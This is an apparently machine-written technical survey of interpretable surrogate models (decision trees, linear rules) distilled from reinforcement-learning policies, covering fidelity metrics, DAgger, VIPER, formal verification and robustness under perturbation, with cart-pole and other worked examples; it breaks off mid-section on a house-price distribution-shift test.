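# Simple surrogate models of agent policies and how faithful they stay under perturbation

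## What a surrogate of a policy is and what fidelity means

A surrogate of a policy is a small, readable model that imitates an agent whose decision rule is too complicated to read. The agent is usually a neural network with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. The surrogate may be a linear formula, a decision tree, a short program or a finite-state machine (a few internal states with rules for moving between them). People study the surrogate to learn about the agent. How much they can learn depends on how closely the two match, which researchers call fidelity, and on whether they still match when conditions change.

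The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Cart-pole, a small standard test problem, illustrates all of it. A pole stands on a cart that runs along a track, and the agent has to keep the pole from falling. In the version on the *Cart Pole* page of Gymnasium, a widely used library of such problems, the state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent has two actions, pushing the cart left or right. Every step earns a reward of 1. An episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. The return is the total reward in an episode, so the maximum here is 500.

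A policy, written π(s), is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each state s. A trained network computes π(s) through layers of multiplications that a reader can't interpret. A surrogate, written g(s), imitates the policy with a simpler rule, which might be a single line: push right if the pole's angle plus its angular velocity is positive, otherwise push left. The policy that the surrogate imitates is called the teacher.

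One more term matters more than it first appears to. The state distribution is how often each state occurs when a given policy acts in a given environment. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, define it as an average over the T steps of an episode:

d(π) = (1/T) · (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T)

where d₁ is the distribution of states at the first step under π, d₂ the distribution at the second, and so on. It belongs to the policy as much as to the environment. A cart-pole episode starts with all four numbers within 0.05 of zero, and a good policy keeps the pole near upright from then on. A pole leaning at ten degrees hardly ever turns up in a competent teacher's record, whereas a clumsy policy passes through that state on the way to every fall. Much of the trouble with surrogates starts here.

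### Global surrogates and their uses

Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and counts 34 works that build a surrogate of a policy. Half of them use decision trees, nine use graphs (including finite-state machines) and five use programs. Another 54 works train a readable policy directly, so there is no original policy to measure its fidelity against.

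A global surrogate is meant to imitate the teacher over all the states it meets, while a local explanation covers one decision. LIME, the best-known local method, makes many slightly altered copies of one input, runs the complex model on them, and fits a simple model to the results. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measures fidelity only on samples generated around the chosen instance, so a good score is not evidence of fidelity elsewhere in the input space. The same model can also be used for both global and local explanation. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) fits a decision tree to an agent's whole policy, then uses the path from the root to one leaf to explain one action. In its search-and-rescue task, a path that checks only for unexplored rooms suggests that the agent is exploring and ignoring the rubble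 in view.

The simplest reason to build a global surrogate is to read it. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) uses distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, to compress a neural controller for an electricity grid into a tree with 100 leaves. The tree's dominant behaviour consists of a few checks on substation settings that lead to two switching actions. A related use is auditing, or finding out what the policy depends on. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), 18% of the splits in the trees test the distance to the nearest target and 12% test how many other agents are in communication. Those trees have about 1,800 internal nodes each at depth 15, so a person will get little more out of them than summaries like this. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025),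 in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, repeat an older warning that a very deep tree can be harder to read than a compact network.

The remaining use is verification, which means proving mathematically that a controller never does some bad thing. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) uses decision trees because their rigid structure lets existing solvers check them efficiently. However, a proof about the tree applies only to the tree. If engineers deploy the tree in place of the network, fidelity to the network matters only as a means to good performance. If they keep the network running and use the tree to explain it, their conclusions about the network are only as reliable as the match between the two.

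### Behaviour cloning and DAgger

Behaviour cloning is the simpler of the two basic ways to fit a surrogate. It uses supervised learning to fit the surrogate to a record of the states the teacher visited and the action it took in each. All the states come from d(π), the teacher's own state distribution.

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2010, gradually adds states that the surrogate itself reaches to the training data. The first round is usually the same as cloning. In each later round, the current surrogate acts in the environment, and the teacher supplies the action it would have taken in each state the surrogate visits, including those it reaches by mistake. DAgger adds these pairs to the dataset and fits a new surrogate to all of it. At the end, one keeps the surrogate that did best on validation. On the cart-pole, a cloned surrogate that lets the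 pole lean to eight degrees may have no training examples from that region, but DAgger adds the teacher's action for that lean to the next round's data.

The gain shows up in how errors add up over an episode. Suppose each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and let C(π) be the teacher's expected total cost over T steps. Let ε be the probability that the surrogate picks a different action from the teacher, averaged over the teacher's states. For a cloned surrogate, Ross and colleagues state the bound

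C(g) ≤ C(π) + T²ε

and note that it is tight: on some problems the extra cost really does grow with the square of T. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short argument for the square. Let the surrogate depart from the teacher with probability ε at each step, and assume the worst, that after one departure it never finds its way back. A departure at the first step can spoil all T steps, a departure at the second can spoil T−1, and so on. The expected damage is

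Tε + (T−1)ε(1−ε) + … + ε(1−ε)^(T−1)

This sum has T terms, none larger than Tε, so it cannot exceed T²ε. With T = 500 and 99% agreement, the sum is about 400 spoiled steps. With 99.9% agreement, it is still about 107. These are worst cases, and an ordinary cart-pole surrogate would usually recover from a single bad push. But a surrogate with 99% agreement on the teacher's states could still drop the pole early in most episodes.

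Now let ε be the disagreement on the surrogate's own states, d(g), and let u be the most extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. Then

C(g) ≤ C(π) + uTε

The proof considers a policy that follows the surrogate for some number of steps and the teacher from then on. Switching to the teacher one step later changes the expected cost only if the two disagree at that step, and then by at most u. Going from all teacher to all surrogate takes T such changes, which add up to at most uTε. When the teacher can recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is a constant and the bound is of order Tε. With u = 1, T = 500 and ε = 0.001, this bound allows half a step of extra cost, compared with 250 steps under the T²ε bound. When a mistake is fatal, u is as large as T and the bound is again of order T²ε. Cart-pole has both kinds of state. One wrong push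 hardly matters when the pole is near upright, while Bastani and colleagues point to a fallen pole as the case in which a single failure loses all later reward.

DAgger's guarantee has the same form. After roughly uT rounds, at least one of the fitted surrogates has a cost of at most C(π) + uTε* plus a constant, where ε* is the lowest average disagreement with the teacher that any model in the surrogate's class could achieve on all the states collected. If the class is too simple to represent the teacher's rule, ε* stays large no matter how many rounds DAgger runs. The proof also requires the loss function to have a convexity property that it lacks for decision trees. The theorem therefore does not strictly apply to decision trees, the most popular kind of surrogate, though DAgger is still a well-motivated heuristic for them.

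*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that cloning with the logarithmic loss, which scores the probability given to the teacher's action, can reduce the dependence on T from quadratic to linear for a deterministic teacher that uses the same rule at every step. This result assumes that the student's class contains the teacher, but a readable surrogate is nearly always chosen from a class that does not. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that in this case any method that minimises a sum of step-by-step losses, including online methods, can do worse than the best model in the class by a factor that grows in proportion to the length of the sequence.

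The problem can be even worse with continuous actions, such as a force of any size instead of a choice between left and right. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs stable systems with smooth teachers in which every smooth, deterministic imitator has an error that grows exponentially with the horizon. The construction pairs two systems with two teachers so that the demonstrations do not determine which pair is present, and an imitator that fits the demonstrations well destabilises at least one of the systems. The paper also shows that plain cloning avoids the problem when the demonstrations cover the states widely enough, which suggests that the quality of the data can matter as much as the fitting method.

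In practice, DAgger tends to work better than cloning. Kohler and colleagues fitted roughly 40,000 small policies (linear rules, trees and small networks) to existing neural teachers, and DAgger did better than cloning on both classic control problems and simulated robots. On the robots and on Atari games, even the best of the fitting methods produced small policies that performed worse on average than their teachers.

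### How to measure fidelity

The commonest measure is action agreement, the share of states in which surrogate and teacher choose the same action. Over a set D of n states it is

agreement = (1/n) · Σ 1{g(s) = π(s)}

where the sum runs over the states in D and 1{…} equals 1 when the two actions match and 0 otherwise. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) uses this formula, and so does the study of communicating agents, on 20,000 held-out pairs of states and actions. Agreement treats every mismatch alike. The power-grid tree matches its teacher's top action in 78.3% of test states, which sounds mediocre, yet its choice is among the teacher's top three in 99.9%. Most of its mismatches are therefore second or third choices. Whether they are harmless is another matter, and agreement cannot settle it.

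When actions are continuous, exact matches almost never happen, and researchers measure distance. The mean squared error is

MSE = (1/n) · Σ (g(s) − π(s))²

and R², the coefficient of determination, compares that error with how much the teacher's output varies:

R² = 1 − Σ (g(s) − π(s))² / Σ (π(s) − m)²

where m is the teacher's mean output over D. A value of 1 is a perfect match, and a value of 0 means that the surrogate does no better than always giving the teacher's average. R² moves with the choice of states even when the error does not. If the teacher's force has a variance of 1 across D, a mean squared error of 0.1 gives an R² of 0.9. On a calmer set of states, where the variance is only 0.1, the same error gives an R² of 0.

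The last common measure is the ratio of returns, J(g)/J(π), where J is the average return. It compares results and ignores individual actions. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) lists the average returns of several neural teachers and of the trees distilled from them, and four of these teacher-tree pairs illustrate the ratio's uses and limits.

| Task | Teacher's return | Tree's return | Ratio |
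|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 488 | 0.98 |
| HalfCheetah (a simulated running robot) | 8898 | 5023 | 0.56 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 | 1.56 |
| Acrobot (a two-link pendulum) | −84 | −86 | 1.02 |

The first two rows read naturally: the cart-pole tree nearly equals its teacher and the robot tree loses almost half the return. In the third row the tree beats its teacher by a wide margin, so it must be doing something different at least some of the time. That is good news for someone who wants a lander and awkward for someone who wants to understand the network. In the last row the returns are negative, and a ratio above 1 belongs to the slightly worse policy. Kohler and colleagues avoid this last problem by rescaling, so that a random agent scores 0 and the teacher scores 1:

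normalised return = (J(g) − J(random)) / (J(π) − J(random))

Each of these figures is an average over a distribution of states that depends on the evaluator's choices. For agreement, MSE and R², the evaluator chooses the set D. For returns, the evaluator chooses the environment and its starting states, and the surrogate's actions then affect which states it reaches. Suppose a cart-pole surrogate agrees with its teacher in every state near upright and in half of the states with a strong lean. If 98% of the recorded states are near upright, its agreement is 99%. On a test set split evenly between the two regions, the same surrogate's agreement is 75%. A fidelity figure is therefore incomplete without its state distribution.

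This happens in real evaluations too. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) examined local surrogates of classifiers and found that most of the sampled test points lay far from the input being explained, in a region where the surrogate happened to agree better with its target. The average agreement was correct for the sampled distribution but a poor guide to agreement near that input. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) gives an example from a control task close to cart-pole. A tree that imitated a pole-balancing network matched the network's forces well when both received the same recorded states. When the tree controlled the system by itself, it switched rapidly between pushing one way and the other, whereas the network's control was smooth.

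### Perturbations

A perturbation is a deliberate change to the observations, states, environment or policy, made to test whether the surrogate and the teacher still agree. Five kinds are common, and each has an example in cart-pole.

- Noise on observations: a random error enters the reading of the pole's angle before either model receives it.
- Unusual starting states: the episode begins with the pole at eight degrees, when the normal limit is about three.
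- Changed dynamics: the pole is heavier or the track has friction, so the same push has a different effect.
- Edits to single features: the experimenter sets the cart's velocity to zero and leaves the other three numbers alone. This isolates what each model depends on, but it can also produce combinations that no real episode would contain.
- Changes to the policy itself: someone rounds the network's weights to save memory, prunes it or trains it further, and the surrogate is now a model of an earlier policy.

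Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sort such changes by the part of the interaction that differs: the starting states, the observations, how the policy runs on its hardware, the dynamics or the reward. They count further training as ordinary learning, not as a shift. Changing the reward alters the returns of two fixed policies but not their actions, so their agreement stays the same. Their main warning, that good results under one kind of change do not establish robustness under another, also applies to surrogates. None of the studies they selected for comparison had tested changes to the observations or to how the policy runs on its hardware.

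Fidelity under perturbation also differs from good performance under perturbation. If a heavier pole makes the teacher fail, and the surrogate fails with the same pushes in the same states, the surrogate is still faithful. One way to compare the two is to give them the same perturbed states and check whether their actions agree. If each instead runs its own episode, errors can compound, so a small difference between their rules can lead them to very different states.

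Agreement can fall for several reasons, and telling them apart takes tests beyond the agreement score. Underfitting means the surrogate fails to match the teacher even on the states used to fit it, because its model class is too simple or the fitting was poor. A coverage gap means the surrogate matches the teacher on those states, but the data did not determine what it should do elsewhere. Concealed behaviour is teacher behaviour that appears only under a rare condition and is absent from ordinary data, whether or not it is intentional. Deception is behaviour that works to give an observer a false belief about how the agent will act, so being hard to predict does not by itself count as deception.

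## Decision trees extracted from game and control policies

In a decision tree, each internal node compares one feature of the state with a threshold, and each leaf gives an action. The best-known method for extracting such a tree from a neural network is VIPER, which Bastani and colleagues built on DAgger. They found that plain DAgger grew much larger trees than the tasks required. DAgger treats all wrong actions alike, although some are harmless and others lose the game. A trained network often contains an estimate of how harmful each wrong action is, and VIPER uses that estimate.

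### How VIPER works

The method relies on two functions of the teacher. V(s) is the expected total reward from state s until the end of the episode if the teacher follows its policy. Q(s,a) is the expected total if the teacher first takes action a and then follows its policy. The difference V(s) − Q(s,a) is therefore the expected reward lost by taking action a once, and it is zero for the teacher's own choice. A deep Q-network, a common type of teacher, estimates Q directly.

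Bastani and colleagues prove that these costs account for the whole gap in return between teacher and surrogate:

J(π) − J(g) = T · (average over d(g) of V(s) − Q(s, g(s)))

The uTε bound assumes that every mistake loses the largest possible amount of reward, u. The equation counts the loss from each mistake separately, so it allows for a surrogate that makes many mistakes that each lose little reward and still collects nearly all of it.

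Q-DAgger is DAgger with a weight on each state,

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s,a)

where the minimum runs over all actions a. The weight is the most that a single wrong action could cost in that state. VIPER adapts Q-DAgger to decision trees, and each round has three steps:

1. As in DAgger, the latest tree plays some episodes, the teacher labels the states visited, and the new pairs of states and actions join the earlier ones.
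2. VIPER draws a new training set from the whole collection, choosing each pair with a probability proportional to w(s).
3. CART, a standard algorithm that builds a tree one split at a time, fits a new tree to that set.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that did best on validation.

Suppose the teacher's estimate of future reward is 400 in each of two cart-pole states. A wrong push lowers the estimate to 399 when the pole is nearly upright and to 10 when it leans steeply, so the states' weights are 1 and 390. If the two states are equally common in the data, CART receives about 390 copies of the steep lean for each copy of the nearly upright state, so it will use its few splits to choose the correct push in the steep lean.

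Some teachers have no Q-function, because their training method adjusts action probabilities directly. For these, VIPER uses the logarithm of the teacher's action probability in place of Q. The weight is then large wherever the teacher gives some action a tiny probability. The weight therefore measures the teacher's confidence, which may be high in states where a mistake would reduce the reward only slightly.

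### An example in which agreement ranks policies wrongly

Bastani and colleagues constructed a small problem to show why it matters how much reward a wrong action loses. The states form a row numbered from −k to k, the agent starts at 0, and an episode has T = 3(k+1) steps. With k = 32, T is 99. The agent receives a reward of 99 for moving down from state −31, or T − α for reaching state 32, at the right-hand end. If α = 0.5, the second reward is 98.5. There are no other rewards, and the agent can collect only one of these two. The teacher walks left to −31, moves down and receives 99.

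Suppose the surrogate class contains only two policies, "always left" and "always right". "Always left" agrees with the teacher everywhere on its path except at −31, where it moves past the prize and earns nothing. "Always right" disagrees with the teacher everywhere except at the last state, but earns 98.5.

| Surrogate | Steps in disagreement | Return | Total cost of its mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
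| Always left | 1 of 99 | 0 | 99 |
| Always right | 98 of 99 | 98.5 | 0.5 |

The second column follows the paper's count over all 99 steps. Both walks end after 33 steps, and counting only those gives 1 of 33 and 32 of 33, with the same ranking. The last column applies the equation. Most of the steps to the right lose nothing, because there is still time to turn round and fetch the larger prize. Only the step from 31 to 32 loses anything, since it gives up 99 for 98.5. The single mistake made by "always left" loses the entire reward.

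A surrogate can therefore agree with the teacher on 99% of actions and still make a fatal error. A high return can also be misleading. "Always right" earns an almost perfect return, but someone who read it to find out where the teacher goes would get the direction backwards. "Always left" describes nearly all of the teacher's walk correctly but omits the one move that was the purpose of the walk. Judging a surrogate as an explanation requires both action agreement and return, plus a list of the states in which the two policies disagree.

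The example supports using the exact loss V(s) − Q(s, g(s)), but not the weight w(s) that VIPER uses in its place. In this problem, an attempt to move where there is no path ends the episode, so trying to move down from an ordinary state loses all 99. The worst action is therefore equally bad in almost every state. This makes the weights equal in those states, and "always left" still scores higher on weighted agreement.

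Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, address this weakness by scoring each possible split according to how much reward the tree's action would lose. They also penalize disagreement with the teacher, since using lost reward alone tended to require larger trees. They compared trees of at most 80 nodes on the Atari game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. Their method scored 21.0, while a version of VIPER that collected data only with the teacher scored −7.6 despite equivalent fidelity.

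Li and colleagues also measured how far the distribution of states each tree visited was from the teacher's, using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are the same. Standard VIPER played about as well as their own method, but its distance was 0.34 and theirs was 0.09. Two trees can therefore perform equally well even though one visits noticeably different states from the teacher. They suspect that VIPER's aggregated training data causes the difference, because it includes states that the teacher might never meet but that still shape the tree.

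Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, shows how little a disagreement rate alone can guarantee. He fits ordered lists of rules to a neural teacher in a setting where future rewards count for less by a factor γ per step. If rewards lie between −R and R, and the surrogate disagrees with the teacher on a share ε of the teacher's states, the loss of return is at most

2Rε / (1 − γ)²

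With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the bound allows a loss of 200 at a disagreement rate of 1%. Returns in that setting can only lie between −100 and 100, so the bound rules nothing out. On a key-and-door task with 16,944 reachable states, weighting each disagreement by the return it actually loses made the bound about 13,700 times tighter in the median run and informative in all fifteen runs. However, both versions average over the states the teacher visits, so disagreements in other states don't affect either one, and a perturbation may lead to those states.

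### The size and performance of the trees

VIPER's trees matched or nearly matched their teachers in return on all four tasks for which Bastani and colleagues give both scores.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's return | Teacher's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Toy Pong (a ball, three walls and one paddle) | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Cart-pole, 200 steps | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

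On Atari Pong, plain DAgger needed a tree with 7,967 nodes to get a perfect score, about ten times as many as VIPER. For a score of 20, DAgger needed 3,459 nodes and VIPER needed 127. This is probably because VIPER uses its splits on the states where a mistake loses a point.

These results cover only return and size. Bastani and colleagues do not report how often the trees choose the teacher's action, and the table gives little indication of it. The cart-pole tree gets a perfect score with one comparison and two actions. This shows that one comparison is enough for the task, but the network may compute something quite different. In Atari Pong, the two policies have different inputs. The teacher takes images, while the tree takes seven numbers extracted from them, such as the ball's position and velocity. A change to the pixels that left those seven numbers intact could therefore change the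 network's action but not the tree's.

The half-cheetah tree reaches 96% of its teacher's return, but its 9,757 nodes are too many for a person to read. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* reports that a tree limited to 1,024 leaves gets a return of 1,815 on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, where the teacher gets 3,917. The study attributes such losses to the size limit. It also shrinks trees by removing the nodes that the policy visits least, checking the return after each cut because some rarely visited nodes turn out to be crucial. Similarly, "always left" failed at a crucial state that it visits only once.

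A tree can underfit even when a good tree of the same size exists. In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer (2023) computed depth-3 trees that directly maximise return and compared them with VIPER trees of the same depth on 13 small tasks. They rescaled returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the best unrestricted policy scores 1. On a 12-by-12 frozen lake, where the agent slips at random and must avoid holes, the VIPER tree scored 0.19 and the directly optimised tree scored 0.68.

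The paper's map of the lake shows that VIPER used some of its tree's eight leaves to copy the teacher's actions on the right-hand side, where the teacher often travels. But the small tree couldn't follow the teacher's route well enough to reach that side, and it had too few leaves left to avoid the holes on the left.

The XOR task, another of the 13, isolates a different cause. The right action depends on two features together, and neither is informative alone. CART, which VIPER uses to fit its trees, chooses one split at a time, and the first split brings no improvement by itself. VIPER scored 0.34, while the directly optimised tree of the same depth scored 1.00, so a tree of that depth could represent a good policy but VIPER's fitting procedure did not find it. Direct optimisation requires a complete description of the environment, however, and after two hours of computation it was still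 well behind VIPER on tic-tac-toe, the task with the most states.

*SPOT* (2025) also argues for optimising a tree's return without a teacher, but a tree fitted that way cannot explain an existing network.

Kohler and colleagues made the broadest comparison of fitting methods, using their roughly 40,000 small policies. They wrote the three methods as one algorithm with two settings. A single round of data gives behaviour cloning, several rounds give DAgger, and turning on the weights w(s) gives Q-DAgger. They found that DAgger outperformed cloning and that Q-DAgger did best on Atari games, which is consistent with the idea that weights help most where a few moments decide the score.

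That last finding has a narrower basis than the total suggests. Only about 400 of the policies were for Atari, and none of those were made by cloning. Kohler and colleagues did not run Q-DAgger on the simulated robots, because it needs a finite set of actions. They also did not run it with teachers that lacked a Q-function, for which VIPER would have used log-probabilities. No class of policy did best everywhere, though trees tended to do best on Atari and small neural networks on classic control. On the Atari game Seaquest, whose state has 180 numbers, none of the small policies reached the target score.

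They judged all these policies by return, so the study is good evidence on how to get a small policy that plays well, but weaker evidence on how to get one that resembles its teacher. The distances Li and colleagues measured on Pong suggest that the best method for one purpose may not be the best for the other.

### Proofs about trees and flaws in trees

One property Bastani and colleagues verified is robustness, or how far a state's features can shift before the policy changes its action. The robustness radius at a state is the largest ε such that the action stays the same as long as no feature moves by more than ε.

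The path to each leaf of a tree is a list of conditions, each on a single feature. For each leaf whose action differs from the current one, a small linear program finds the smallest shift in the input that would satisfy every condition on the path. The tree's radius is the smallest of these shifts.

Suppose a cart-pole tree pushes right if the angle is above 0.02. Otherwise, it pushes right if the angular velocity is above 0.5, and left if not. At an angle of 0 and an angular velocity of 0.3, it pushes left. Reaching the first "right" leaf takes an increase of more than 0.02 in the angle, and reaching the second takes an increase of more than 0.2 in the angular velocity, so the radius is the smaller of these distances, 0.02.

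For the Atari Pong tree, computing the radius within which the tree's action stays the same took less than three seconds for each of five random states, and the radii ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. Reluplex, a verifier for neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the same states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. However, Reluplex was checking a separate network trained on the same seven numbers as the tree, not the teacher that the tree imitates. The comparison shows that trees are faster to verify, but it gives no radius for the teacher. The tree's radius can't be used for the teacher either, because the teacher may switch actions within a region where the tree does not.

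A stronger proof was possible for toy Pong, in which the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen and the ball bounces off the top and sides. The tree and the motion of the ball are both linear within each of a finite number of regions, so the claim that the tree never loses can be written as a logical formula. It is enough to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. Bastani and colleagues used Z3, an automated solver, to search for a case that violates the formula.

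Z3 found that the paddle can oscillate and miss the ball when the ball starts near the edge of the screen. The problem had not appeared in testing, where the tree averaged a perfect score. Bastani and colleagues found that they could fix it either by adding a node at the top of the tree with a safer action for that region or by making the paddle slightly longer. After either change, Z3 proved that the tree never loses.

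The original network did not have this flaw, so anyone who used the tree to describe the network would have reported a weakness that only the tree had. The proof for the repaired tree does not extend to the network either, and Bastani and colleagues note that they cannot rule out other counterexamples for the network. Because a surrogate can fail where its teacher does not, running the teacher from the same state is the way to find out whether it shares the failure.

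A tree sometimes shares a flaw with the network it was extracted from. In a second cart-pole experiment, Bastani and colleagues checked whether the controller was stable, meaning that it brings the system back to rest at its target. Neither the tree nor its network was stable, because the reward only required the pole to stay up. They obtained a provably stable tree by extracting it from a classical controller designed for stability instead.

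Garrido-Merchán reports another case in which trees failed under perturbation. He fitted trees to a policy for a grid world in which the agent must fetch a key and open a door. When the agent's position was given as absolute coordinates, the trees matched the policy on the 8-by-8 grid used for fitting but earned no reward on 6-by-6 or 16-by-16 grids. A list of nine rules that used the direction of the key, door and goal scored 0.95 and 0.99 on those grids, close to the original policy's scores. The data from one grid size did not determine what a coordinate should mean on another, so the choice of features caused this coverage gap.

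The length of time a proof covers also matters. Bastani and colleagues used a linear approximation of the physics to prove that their cart-pole tree keeps the pole up for the first ten steps. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) extracted 21 new VIPER trees for cart-pole and tried to verify them for 200 steps, but none passed. Their verifier can reject safe trees because it slightly overestimates the set of reachable states, but they also found actual episodes that failed for 20 of the 21 trees.

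One of these trees had a nearly perfect average return and failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. A test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including such a failure. The tree also passed verification for ten steps. König and colleagues tested only the trees, so it is unknown whether the teacher also fails from those 12 states.

### From a verified tree to a network

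With several agents, the state distribution depends on every agent's policy. In *MAVIPER*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) extended VIPER to this setting in two ways. Their first method fits one tree per agent while the other agents keep their neural policies, so each tree learns to act beside expert teammates, though in use it would act beside other trees. Their second method grows all the trees together and predicts what the other trees will do, and it produced better coordination in three simulated environments. They judged the trees by performance because they meant to deploy them instead of the networks.

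*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* has the more ambitious aim of learning about the networks. Its agents are simulated drones that exchange messages while capturing three targets on a 20-by-20 grid. The study fits one tree per drone. With five drones, action agreement was 91.2% at depth 10, 97.9% at depth 15 and 98.3% at depth 20. Going from depth 15 to 20 more than doubled the number of nodes, to about 4,200 per tree, and raised agreement by 0.4 percentage points.

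The choice of inputs mattered far more than the extra depth. Trees of depth 15 that used only the drones' raw observations reached 78.2%. Adding features such as distances to targets raised this to 89.4%, then adding features of the messages raised it to 94.7%, and adding features of the task raised it to 97.9%. An auditor who had stopped at 78.2% might have suspected that the networks were doing something strange, when the tree lacked the features it needed.

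The study then translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in a random process, and checked 18 properties. Sixteen held. The calculated probability of a collision was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. The two properties that failed concerned capturing all the targets in time and dividing up roles.

What does this prove about the networks? The study offers a bound. If the tree disagrees with the network at a rate ε, and an episode has H steps, then

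P(collision under the network) ≤ P(collision under the tree) + H·ε

With H = 200 and ε = 0.021, the right-hand side is about 4.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no information, as the study acknowledges. For the bound to keep the network's risk under the 1% limit, ε would have to be at most 0.000035, or one disagreement in about 28,600 decisions. The held-out set contained 20,000 decisions, too few to establish such a rate even with no disagreements.

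The study therefore ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes. The drones collided in 0.2% of episodes, close to the 0.3% calculated from the trees. The match was looser for teamwork, with all the targets captured in 48.2% of episodes compared with a calculated 43.8%. This is because the trees and networks disagreed mostly in situations that involved teamwork. About 68% of the disagreements occurred where a drone had at least three others in communication range, and only 7% occurred within two cells of another drone, where a wrong move could cause a collision.

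This is good evidence that agents controlled by the networks rarely collide under the tested conditions, but it comes from running the networks and didn't require a tree. The proof concerns a simplified model in which the trees sometimes act at random and statistical estimates replace some of the neighbours. For the networks, the proof only suggests which properties to test and where disagreements might matter.

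Both the proof and the simulations assume that the drones start at uniformly random positions. The study notes that clustered or adversarial starts could give different results, and suggests verifying the trees again for those starts without refitting them. This would show how the trees behave from the new positions but not how the networks do, because the 97.9% agreement between them was measured on uniformly random starts and could be much lower on others.

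## Linear surrogates, their failure under shift and attempts to make them robust

A linear surrogate multiplies each feature of the state by a fixed weight and adds up the products. If the action is a continuous quantity such as a force, the total is the action. If the agent chooses from a list of actions, the surrogate computes one total per action and picks the action with the largest. The entire policy fits in a few lines, so a reader can check it by hand. But the weights are the same in every state, whereas a neural policy can respond to a feature one way in some states and the opposite way in others.

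### A MountainCar policy in three lines

Kohler and colleagues print a linear policy for MountainCar, a test problem in which a car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb the hill on the right. In Gymnasium's *Mountain Car*, the state consists of the car's position p, between −1.2 and 0.6, and its velocity v, between −0.07 and 0.07. The car starts at rest somewhere between −0.6 and −0.4 and has to reach 0.5. At each step it can accelerate left, coast or accelerate right. The surrogate scores the three actions as follows:

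left = 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575

coast = −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.630

right = −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

At position −0.5 and velocity 0, the scores are 0.0905 for left, −0.5275 for coasting and 0.4355 for right, so the car accelerates right. The choice between left and right flips where their scores are equal, which gives

v = (1.732p + 0.521) / 39.067

At position −0.5, the velocity threshold is about −0.009. If the car is rolling left faster than that, the surrogate accelerates left. Otherwise it accelerates right, except above a velocity of 0.067, close to the speed limit, where it coasts.

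A reader can work out by hand how the surrogate drives the car. Its policy is roughly "push the way you are already moving", but the velocity at which it switches direction depends on the position. That velocity is almost exactly zero at −0.3 and positive further right. By Gymnasium's equations of motion, a car that starts at −0.5 and accelerates right stops at about −0.27. Just before it stops, the surrogate switches to accelerating left, which sends the car back through the valley faster than gravity alone would.

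We can't tell from the three lines how closely they match the network. Kohler and colleagues fitted their linear policies by regression on the teachers' actions and judged them by return. The surrogate's border between left and right is a straight line in the plane of position and velocity. If the network's border curves, the surrogate must disagree with the network somewhere, and its errors will tend to fall where the data are sparse. A perturbation can move the car into those states.

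### How much of a network a line can capture

For a teacher f with a numerical output, the best linear surrogate g is the linear function with the smallest average squared difference from f over a chosen distribution of inputs. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, defines the linearity score of a network as the R² of this fit:

λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

Here E is the average over the inputs and Var is the variance. A score of 1 means the network is linear over those inputs.

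As a check, Eshbaugh trained a network on the curve x·sin(x) for x between −4 and 4. The curve is symmetric about zero, so the best line through it is flat. The network fitted the curve with an R² of 0.98, and its linearity score was −0.01.

In a second test, the network predicted medical insurance costs with an R² of 0.87, compared with 0.78 for a linear model fitted directly to the costs. The network's linearity score was 0.92, yet the linear surrogate predicted the costs with an R² of only 0.67. Eshbaugh's explanation is that the surrogate misses the nonlinear part of the network, which gives the network its advantage. That explains why the surrogate did worse than the network, but not why it did worse than the linear model fitted directly to the costs.

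The least-squares line fitted to the costs equals the line fitted to the network's predictions plus the line fitted to its errors. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits to the same data, the gap between 0.67 and 0.78 would mean that the network's errors followed a linear trend. A surrogate of the network reproduces such a trend, as it should if the aim is to describe the network.

Eshbaugh tested distribution shift using California house prices. He trained on the middle 80% of the income distribution, then repeated the measurements on the lowest and highest 10%. The errors in the table are root mean squared errors against the actual prices.

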